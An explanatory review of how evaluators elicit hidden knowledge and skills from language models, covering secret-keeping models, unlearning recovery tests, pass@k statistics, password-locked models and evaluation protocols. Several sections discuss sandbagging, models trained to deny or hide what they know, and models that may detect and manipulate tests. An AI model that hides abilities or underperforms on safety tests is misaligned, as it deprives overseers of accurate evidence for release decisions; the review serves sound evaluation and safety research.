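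Asking the Taboo models directly for their secret word never worked. When another model read their hints and made ten guesses, at least one guess was right for 95% of the models. This shows that the models held the word, but the hints were meant to make it guessable, so the method might fail with a secret that affects a model's answers less openly. Methods that read the models' activations found the word for 35% of the models when allowed one candidate per attempt, and for 55% to 75% when allowed five.

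In a second study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) added two other kinds of secret. Some models followed a coded instruction in the prompt without revealing what it said. Others gave advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. On tasks that required the secret, these models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in the prompt. This confirmed that they had learned it.

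The researchers then gave a smaller model the results of each elicitation method and had it guess the secret. For all three kinds of secret, the best methods used only the secret-keeping model's text and worked by changing the context in which that model had to answer. Reading its activations also helped consistently, but less.

A direct question can therefore fail to elicit a fact that a model has learned and uses in its answers. But these models failed to state their secrets because the researchers had trained them not to. An ordinary model that gives the wrong manufacturer for a bus has had no such training, so the methods that reveal a secret may not work on it.

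### Missing knowledge or failed recall?

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examines whether most factual errors come from missing knowledge or failed recall. It covers 13 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the tested facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering directly. When they could reason first, they failed to recall only 11% to 12%. If answering directly counts as the simple prompt, the elicitation gap is between 14 and 23 percentage points.

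Recall was worst for less popular facts and depended on the direction of the question, much as in the experiments on reversal. Larger models encoded more facts, but recall improved less than encoding did, so failed recall made up a larger share of their errors.

The 95% to 98% figure depends on what counts as encoded. Easier tests let more facts pass, and a model can pass some tests partly by guessing, as with the choice between three Persian verses. The improvement with reasoning is stronger evidence, because the model had to produce the answer itself in both conditions. A fact that appears after reasoning, without a web search, was probably in the weights, unless the model could deduce or guess it.

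*Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons why reasoning helps a model answer questions such as who someone is married to, even though there is nothing to work out. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, which helps regardless of what the tokens contain. Writing down related facts also makes the model more likely to produce the right answer. For example, listing a singer's albums can lead it to the name of the record label. Accuracy improved further when the researchers favoured reasoning without false statements.

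Telling a model to think harder helps less. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that already reasons before it answers. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved its results by only 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of questions.

Further training can also make recall more reliable. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes rewarding a model on the rare occasions when it samples the right answer, which makes that answer more probable. According to the paper, this improves the model's access to facts it already has and adds no new ones. But the rewards carry information about which answers are right, so the claim needs to be tested on facts that were not among the training questions. The method also requires the right answer to appear occasionally, so it would have nothing to reward in the cases from *Inside-Out*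 where 1,000 samples contained no right answer.

### Does unlearning remove facts or hide them?

Developers sometimes use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as knowledge that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The model usually does badly on questions about the subject afterwards, but a wrong answer is no better evidence that it lacks the knowledge than a wrong answer before unlearning.

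Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell the difference. They start with facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. The test has four steps:

1. Apply the unlearning method to all the facts.
2. Divide the facts at random into five groups.
3. Retrain the model on four of the groups.
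4. Ask about the fifth group, which was not part of the retraining.

If unlearning has erased the facts in the fifth group, retraining on the other four can't bring them back, because neither the weights nor the retraining data would show whether, for example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has only made the model less likely to give answers of this kind, retraining can reverse that tendency for all of them at once, and the model can then state the facts in the fifth group without being taught them again. Retraining on the fifth group itself would not distinguish the two cases, because the model could relearn the facts.

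Deeb and Roger measured the result by comparing the model with the original, after both had gone through the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the fifth group}}$$

The experiments covered three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. With one method, many of the facts came back even after unlearning strong enough to ruin performance on other subjects.

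The questions were multiple choice with four options, so 88% slightly overstates how much the model recovered. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model has regained about 45 of its original 55 points above chance, or 83%. A method that erased everything would still have a recovery rate of about 31% from guessing.

Deeb and Roger used random birthdays of invented people to check that the facts in one group don't reveal those in another. They took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, trained it on four groups, and asked it about the fifth. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing. They did not run this control on the real facts, which may be less independent of one another.

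When a model was first taught the birthdays by fine-tuning and then put through unlearning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to what complete erasure would give. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from the original training, so an unlearning method that passes a test on invented facts could still fail on the knowledge it is meant to remove.

A high recovery rate is strong evidence that unlearning only hid the facts, but a low rate doesn't prove that it erased them, because if a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some might not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger tested one hard case, a model they had trained to hide some people's birthdays but not others'. They knew the hidden birthdays were still in the weights because they had stored them in the first half of the model's layers and then changed only the second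 half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays had fallen from 98% to 35%, and the retraining test raised it to 83%.

The paper also mentions that classifiers on activations do poorly on models treated with one of the unlearning methods, even though people can still extract the knowledge in other ways. A classifier's failure to find knowledge is therefore not good evidence of erasure either. The retraining test is unsuitable for skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts so that learning one doesn't help a model learn the others.

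### Leaving the facts out from the start

A developer can avoid the problem by filtering the facts out of the training data, so that the weights don't contain them and elicitation can't recover them. The model that never learned the birthdays is a small example. After retraining on four groups, it scored 31.2% on the fifth, whereas a model whose facts are only hidden can return almost to its original score.

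Deeb and Roger call filtering impractical because training sets are so large and the developer would have to retrain the model. That is a serious obstacle for an existing model, but less so for one the developer is about to train anyway.

Finding every version of a fact is the harder problem. A filter for exact passages misses near-copies, and facts are even harder to filter because a text can paraphrase them, translate them, or mention them in passing. A model may also be able to deduce a missing fact from others that remain.

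A filter that removes a subject from training data will probably miss only a few mentions, and these may all have similar wording. In the experiment with invented biographies, a model that saw a fact in only one wording memorised it but could not answer questions about it. A model trained on filtered data could therefore fail every question about the subject, even after fine-tuning on related questions, and still be able to recite a passage that contains the answer. To find such a passage, a developer would have to search the training data again or prompt the model with the openings of texts that the filter may have missed.

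## How far do capability scores rise above the one-prompt result?

Unlike a memorised passage, a skill can produce many correct outputs. Two programs that sort a list correctly may not share a single line, so the tester needs a checker, such as a set of tests that compare each program's output with the expected result. A checker can still pass a faulty program if its tests are weak, or accept the right answer to a maths problem when the model's reasoning was wrong.

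Fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal it, so a higher score afterwards doesn't show that the model already had the ability. Repeated attempts avoid this problem because they don't change the weights.

### Repeated attempts

Testers usually report the result of repeated attempts as pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. They could simply make *k* attempts and see whether any is right, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. The standard method, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to the 2021 paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, is to make a larger number of attempts, *n*, and count the correct ones, *c*:

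$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@*k* is one minus the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from *n* are all wrong. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. Pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 0.20. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 attempts, and 56 of those sets contain only wrong attempts, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The elicitation gap between one attempt and five is about 58 percentage points.

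With a success rate of 0.20, the earlier formula for extraction probability, 1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵, gives only 0.67. The formula is correct if the tester knows the true success rate, but if the rate is estimated from a few attempts, the result is too low on average.

The method assumes that the attempts are independent and that *n* is reasonably large compared with *k*. *Beyond Pass@k* warns against applying it to the test cases of a single program. If a program passes 8 of 10 tests, entering *n* = 10 and *c* = 8 gives a pass@3 of 100%, although the program is wrong. Small samples can also miss a skill. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. If it does, the estimate is zero for every *k*.

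Repeated attempts alone can raise a model's score by more than 40 percentage points. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, on problems from the AIME, an American school maths competition. The score rises from 6.5% to 47.0% as the number of attempts grows.

### When guessing looks like skill

A model guessing at random on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right. Its chance of being right at least once in ten guesses is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Pass@10 on a multiple-choice test is therefore almost worthless as evidence of knowledge.

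Repeated guessing can also solve open questions if few answers are plausible. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Beyond Pass@k*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts per problem, but random guesses among those 30 values would solve about 97% of the problems within 100 attempts each.

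Dragoi and colleagues suggest reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, A reaches 99.9% and B stays at 50%. If at least 80% of attempts must be correct, A scores zero and B still scores 50%.

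Pass@*k* turns out to be a weighted average of these scores:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

For *k* = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on success rates below 1%, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model ever gets a problem right, rather than how often. On five kinds of maths problem, the same 7-billion-parameter model got at least one attempt in five right on 14.9% of problems, but at least four in five right on only 1.1%.

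As with extracted text, the right threshold depends on whether the user can check each output. Someone who relies on a single answer needs a high success rate.

### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

Much of the recent work on pass@*k* comes from a dispute about reinforcement learning. When developers use it for maths and programming, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This usually raises the model's score on a single attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the model has learned to solve new problems or has become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes.

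Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable. They compared models before and after this training on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

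Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set of school maths problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest and gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of them. On the harder AIME problems, it did so for five of the six clear cases. These numbers are small, but the base models also caught up in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

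Wen, Liu and colleagues reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that an attempt should count only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked its judgements by hand. The result depends on whether the judge recognises a base model's valid but untidy reasoning. It also doesn't explain the programming results, although they cite another study in which the trained model kept its lead on newer programming problems.

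Some conclusions go further than the evidence supports. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its finding that reinforcement learning adds nothing new "decisive", but it tested only 30 problems. The trained model's advantage at 4 to 16 attempts was about 4.8 percentage points, or less than two problems.

A model could plausibly lose solutions during training because it finds them too rarely for training to reinforce them. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, considers a problem that the base model solves in 1% of attempts. The model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. But if training uses groups of eight attempts, 92% of the groups contain no correct one, so there is usually nothing to reward. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's outputs less varied, and the rare solution may disappear before training has reinforced it. Zhou reduced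 the loss by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on problems where the base model had failed all eight attempts.

Training on another model's solutions had a different effect. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, which is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model new abilities.

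### Skills that the base model never shows

If the base model never solves a problem in any practical number of attempts, reinforcement learning may have no existing ability to amplify. Qu (2026) tested this in *Primitives and Paths* with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds three to the first digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both.

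Qu first gave small models different training histories and then put them all through the same reinforcement learning. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

| Training before reinforcement learning | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, never combined | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
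| Both operations, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

The first model could perform each operation perfectly but never combined them, and reinforcement learning didn't help. A hundred examples produced a few successes, which reinforcement learning then made more frequent. Pass@64 also rose, so the model could now solve problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts.

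A second model, Gemma-3-1B, also scored zero before reinforcement learning when it had never seen the operations combined, with no successes in 9,600 attempts. After reinforcement learning, its pass@1 averaged 47.6%. Qu found in the training logs that, before the training, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000, so a test with 9,600 attempts would probably find no successes.

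Testing each part of a skill separately can also mislead. Some of Qu's models learned the adding operation only from combined examples. They scored between 0% and 1% when asked to perform it alone, but used it correctly within some complete solutions.

Other experiments on combining skills give mixed results. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that models could learn new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement unless earlier training had included some problems that combined skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of maths problems, models improved greatly on the individual skills they practised but still scored near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Qu's results suggest that these findings differ because a few rare successes before training can decide the outcome. But Qu used toy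 problems and models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

The strongest evidence for new skills comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final symbol, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that were not in its earlier training, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

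The result also held for Qwen3-4B on the task of simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. In seven of nine cases, the trained model also correctly applied a simplification that no example had shown and the training had never required.

The problems were hard mainly because the ordinary step-by-step solution didn't fit within the token limit. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved some of them without shortcuts. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a new method, but they are weaker evidence that it lets a model solve a new kind of problem.

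Whether training added a skill or revealed one the model already had therefore depends partly on how many attempts count as a fair test. A tester who runs a thousand attempts will probably miss a solution that appears once in 21,000, and may then credit later training with a solution that a million attempts would have turned up beforehand.

### Prompts, tools and agent software

The wording of a prompt can change a score without any training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Worked examples can raise scores, as they did in Villuri and colleagues' logic test.

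Prompt format also affects the comparison between base and trained models. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, and the models often produced badly formatted or meaningless answers. Some of the trained models' advantage when each model gets one attempt may therefore come from learning how to present an answer.

A prompt can also give too much help. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a skill if a prompt can bring it out without providing the skill itself. To test whether a model can translate French words, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but shouldn't include a French–English dictionary. Qu proposes measuring the effect of partial help by giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and recording how often it finishes. If the score rises sharply, the model may be able to carry out the steps but not plan them, or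 it may have less left to do.

Tools let a model do things that it couldn't do without them in any number of attempts. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model that doesn't know the answer has to search for the director and then search for that person's nationality. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each attempt. With up to 64 attempts and five rounds of searching, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 77 of 100 chained questions like this. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, including five it had failed before, but failed one it had previously solved.

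Six changed questions are too few to support Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning with tools adds real capability. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, at least five of the six would be gains about one time in nine. On maths problems without tools, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three, so some change of this size is noise. The result is clearer for fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same training problems, which lowered the score on chained questions to 73. The two trained models differed on ten questions, and the reinforcement-learning model solved nine of them. Fine-tuning can therefore give a lower score than the simple prompt, and a tester who tried only fine-tuning would underestimate the model.

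An agent is a model that acts over many steps, and the software that runs it sets other limits that affect its score, such as how many turns it can take. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, varied this number in programming, database, tool-use and game tasks. Agents trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when they had plenty of turns. With only a few turns, their lead shrank, and on some tasks the base model did better.

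The reason seems to be that the trained agents were better at recovering from mistakes. In the same situation, their next step was better than the base model's only 46.8% of the time in programming and 42.8% in a simple grid game. But when the researchers inserted a wrong step, the trained agent completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. In the game, the figures were 51.3% and 38.6%. An agent can recover only if it has turns left after the mistake, so a strict turn limit can hide this ability completely.

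### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

In most of these experiments, nobody knows the highest score the model could reach, so it is hard to say how much an elicitation method has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and a tester without the password tries to match it.

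The researchers hid the ability to write code, solve maths problems, explain errors in code and answer multiple-choice questions. In the programming test, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a model with 1 billion parameters. They then tried to recover the skills by fine-tuning:

- **With good examples**, a single one was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. The final scores came close to the score with the password, except in explaining errors in code.
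- **With examples from a weaker model**, the locked model did better than the model that wrote them, but often stayed well below its score with the password, however many examples it received.
- **With rewards for correct answers and no examples**, reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill in writing code and explaining errors. It did much worse on maths, because the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved the problems and so produced too few right answers to reward.

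A single solved problem can't teach a model to solve hundreds of different ones, so these large increases are good evidence that fine-tuning revealed a skill the model already had. The researchers also locked one model on both maths and programming, and examples from one subject restored performance in both. This is similar to the experiment in which training on Murakami brought out passages by other authors.

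Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier version of Claude. Given the result with weaker examples, the test could have understated what Claude 3 could do if the earlier model's answers were poor.

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), made the hidden skills harder to recover. Besides ordinary password-locked models, it used models trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations when the password is missing. It compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which changes the activations directly while the model runs.

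| Hidden skill | Prompting | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, both kinds of model | recovered it | failed | recovered it |
| Writing code, circuit-broken models | failed | failed | recovered it |

Combining several prompting techniques worked better than using one. Even so, a tester who could only write prompts would have found the hidden knowledge in the multiple-choice test but missed the programming skill in the circuit-broken model. The tasks may partly explain the difference, since choosing a letter requires one correct token and a working program requires hundreds.

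### Do natural gaps work the same way?

In these experiments, whether a model uses its hidden skill depends simply on whether the password is present. An ordinary model's failures may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models to perform well with the password, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to elicit. In an ordinary model, the skill may be harder to elicit, and the model may never produce a success for reinforcement learning to reward.

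They checked one of these concerns in a small artificial task. Some models learned the skill first and the password rule later, while others learned both together from the start. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as many examples, though still a small number. This suggests that recovery was easy in the main experiments partly because the lock was added at the end of training.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies showed that some gaps nobody created on purpose resist fine-tuning. So although a method that fails on locked models is clearly unreliable, one that succeeds may still miss a skill that nobody deliberately hid.

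Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. A developer could train a model to do badly in safety tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. A model could also underperform on its own if it recognised a test and had a reason to avoid a high score. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results on locked models more informative about sandbagging than about accidental failures, since a model that withholds a good answer can probably produce it easily. But they did not test models built to resist fine-tuning, which a developer trying to deceive inspectors might use.

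A few examples could raise a model's score a lot by clarifying a confusing prompt or an unfamiliar answer format, so a large jump doesn't show that the model was sandbagging.

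## What should an evaluation do and report instead of a single-prompt score?

A model can score much higher with many attempts than with one, and both scores can be correct. An evaluator should choose which to report based on the claim the score has to support.

### Choosing the claim first

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| How the model typically behaves | Many realistic requests, the settings of the finished product, and the average score |
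| What a determined user could get | The methods and budget that such a user has, and the best score they reach |
| What the model can't do, whoever tries | The strongest methods available, including fine-tuning, and an argument that nothing stronger would change the result |

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. Evaluators should score every model's outputs by the same rules, but they may use different prompts for different models to find out what each can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's ability.

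One prompt is enough for some claims. If a model recites a whole chapter after a single request, and a negative control rules out other explanations, the evaluator has shown that the model can recite it. One prompt may also be enough when a product always uses the same one, such as a program that sends every customer's email to a model with fixed instructions. The evaluator still needs to test many emails, but has no reason to try other instructions. A developer who wants to know whether an update has broken something can run the same prompt on the old and new versions.

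The result from one prompt can't support a claim that a model is unable to do something. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether engineers could get the model to solve more tasks, or how much each extra hour of work would raise it.

### The UK protocol

In July 2025, UK AISI published a summary of how its own teams run such experiments, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. In the order an evaluator would follow them, the main steps are:

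1. Set a baseline, such as the score with a simple query. Without one, nobody can tell how much a method added.
2. Choose the type of analysis, for example a comparison of two prompts on the same tasks.
3. Run a small pilot study to find faults before spending the full budget.
4. Keep the tasks used for development apart from those used for the final score, and check for differences between the two sets that could distort the result.
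5. Find and fix gross failures, such as an agent that never opens the file it has to edit.
6. Work through the methods that could raise the score. These include prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another.
7. Report the methods that failed as well as those that worked, in a standard format, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

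The institute also varies its methods to match the technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power of the different people who might misuse a model. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have. It regards the norms for the more creative parts of the work as still evolving, so two competent teams could follow the protocol and get different scores.

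Step 5 is hard because an evaluator has to decide which failures to fix. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, suggests sorting them. A failure is "spurious" if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Some failures fall in between, because a fix for one kind of task would cause trouble on others. Evaluators should correct spurious failures even during the final test, or count those runs as successes, and leave the real ones uncorrected.

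Counting refusals as successes is cautious when estimating an upper bound, since someone might remove the refusals by fine-tuning. But it would be an error when estimating typical behaviour. METR describes its advice as informed guesswork that it had not tested in experiments.

### Choosing a method on some tasks and scoring it on others

The best of many prompts looks better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on 100 tasks, and each prompt has the same 40% chance of solving any task. Luck alone spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of

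$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{100}}\approx 4.9\text{ percentage points}$$

The highest of 50 independent scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will score about 51%. If the simple prompt is one of the other 49, the elicitation gap will appear to be about 11 percentage points, although it is actually zero. On 100 new tasks, the winning prompt will score about 40%.

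The more methods an evaluator tries, the more likely it is that the best measured score is inflated by chance. An estimated gap is therefore a safe lower bound only if the evaluator picks the best method on one set of tasks and measures that method's score on another.

The International Network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for free experimentation, 70–80% for tuning the method, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final test. With 100 tasks, that leaves about 25 for the final score, and at a success rate of 50% the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb. An evaluator with thousands of tasks can use a much smaller share for tuning.

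A final score far below the tuning score suggests that the method suits only the tuning tasks. METR recommends also testing a version with less tuning, in case the extra tuning has worsened performance on new tasks.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails all of *n* independent trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

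$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failures, the success rate could still be as high as 1%. The limit of 3 in a million for VaultGemma came from the same rule.

The limit applies only to the prompt and the kind of task in the trials. Another prompt could succeed 90% of the time. The limit also assumes independent trials, which repeated runs of the same task may not be. If an evaluator runs 30 tasks ten times each, the model may fail all 300 runs. But if it tends to solve a task either every time or never, the nine extra runs per task add almost nothing, and the model could still solve about 10% of tasks of this kind.

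An unwanted output that occurs on average once in 1,000 trials has a 74% chance of never appearing in 300 trials, but would appear about 1,000 times in a million uses. To lower the upper limit on an unwanted output's rate to one in a million, an evaluator would need three million trials in which it never appeared.

### Forecasting rare outputs

When a trial doesn't produce the unwanted output, the probability of that output is still informative, because it could be 1% or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict what will happen with far more queries than they test. They measure each query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour and how fast the highest chances rise as the number of queries grows.

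Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*,

$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

where *c* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest test queries. Each tenfold increase in *n* then multiplies the logarithm of *Q* by the same fraction. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a chance of at least 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a chance of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, so the fraction is three-quarters. The next exponents are −2.25 and about −1.69. Among 100,000 queries, the riskiest should therefore have about a 2% chance of producing the behaviour, twenty times the highest chance in the test.

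Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The dangerous error is a forecast that is too low, which happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

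The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. The method is good enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear after release, but one reassuring forecast is weak evidence that it won't. The forecasts depend on only ten queries, and in most of the experiments the researchers measured the probability of a particular text or keyword, which is only a stand-in for useful instructions.

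Low-risk queries also matter when there are many of them. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that future use will include a query above some chosen level of risk. If a share *F* of queries is at or below that level, the chance that at least one of *n* queries is above it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. If one query in 100,000 is above the level, 300,000 queries have a 95% chance of including one, which is the 3/*n* rule in reverse.

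All these forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries. People who learn from failed attempts and change their approach break that assumption.

### When does elicitation put a limit on risk?

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because even strong elicitation could not get it to do anything dangerous. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what this argument requires. The evaluator chooses a measure of harm, finds a test task that resembles the harmful task or is an easier part of it, elicits the best performance on the test task, and extrapolates from the result to the harm.

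To assess misuse by people, a team of testers stands in for those who might misuse the model. If the testers are at least as capable as those people, the team's result is an upper limit on what they could get the model to do. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to try. The argument fails if anyone can download the weights, because no team can stand in for every researcher who may improve elicitation methods in later years. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test as methods improve.

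The argument is harder to make if the model itself may do worse in the test than in real use, for instance by sandbagging. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task may correct this, but the result is a limit only if three assumptions hold:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A model that underperforms on the test tasks also does so on the fine-tuning tasks | If ten tasks are split five and five, the model may hold back on only one, which happens to be in the test set |
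| The training signal penalises underperformance | Human examples may be worse than the model's own best work, and human graders may not recognise that work |
| Training then removes the underperformance | There may be too few examples, or the model may never try the strategies that reinforcement learning would reward |

The second failure can occur even when a model isn't better than people at everything. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent that learned to copy the humans might give up a strategy that suited it better.

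Experiments with locked models partly support the third assumption, but they can only show that a method recovers a level of skill that researchers have already seen. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". It judged that the models of the time were probably incapable of targeted sandbagging, in which case prompting a version trained not to refuse would be enough. The premise that models can't do this is weaker now. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. The International Network tells evaluators to report any output in which a model mentions that it is being tested, and adds that a model may notice the test without mentioning it.

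The argument is strongest when the risk is that people will misuse a model before the next test and the model's weights stay secure. It supports much less confidence when the model might be hiding an ability or when anyone can modify it.

### What official rules and company policies require

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly requires companies that sign its safety chapter to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. At a minimum, companies must match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, as well as the tools and software it will have in ordinary use.

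The code also says evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to the model's internal activations and output probabilities, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. They should have enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. For most risks, the code considers at least 20 working days appropriate. It sets no minimum number of prompts or attempts, so how much testing it requires depends largely on how regulators interpret "state of the art".

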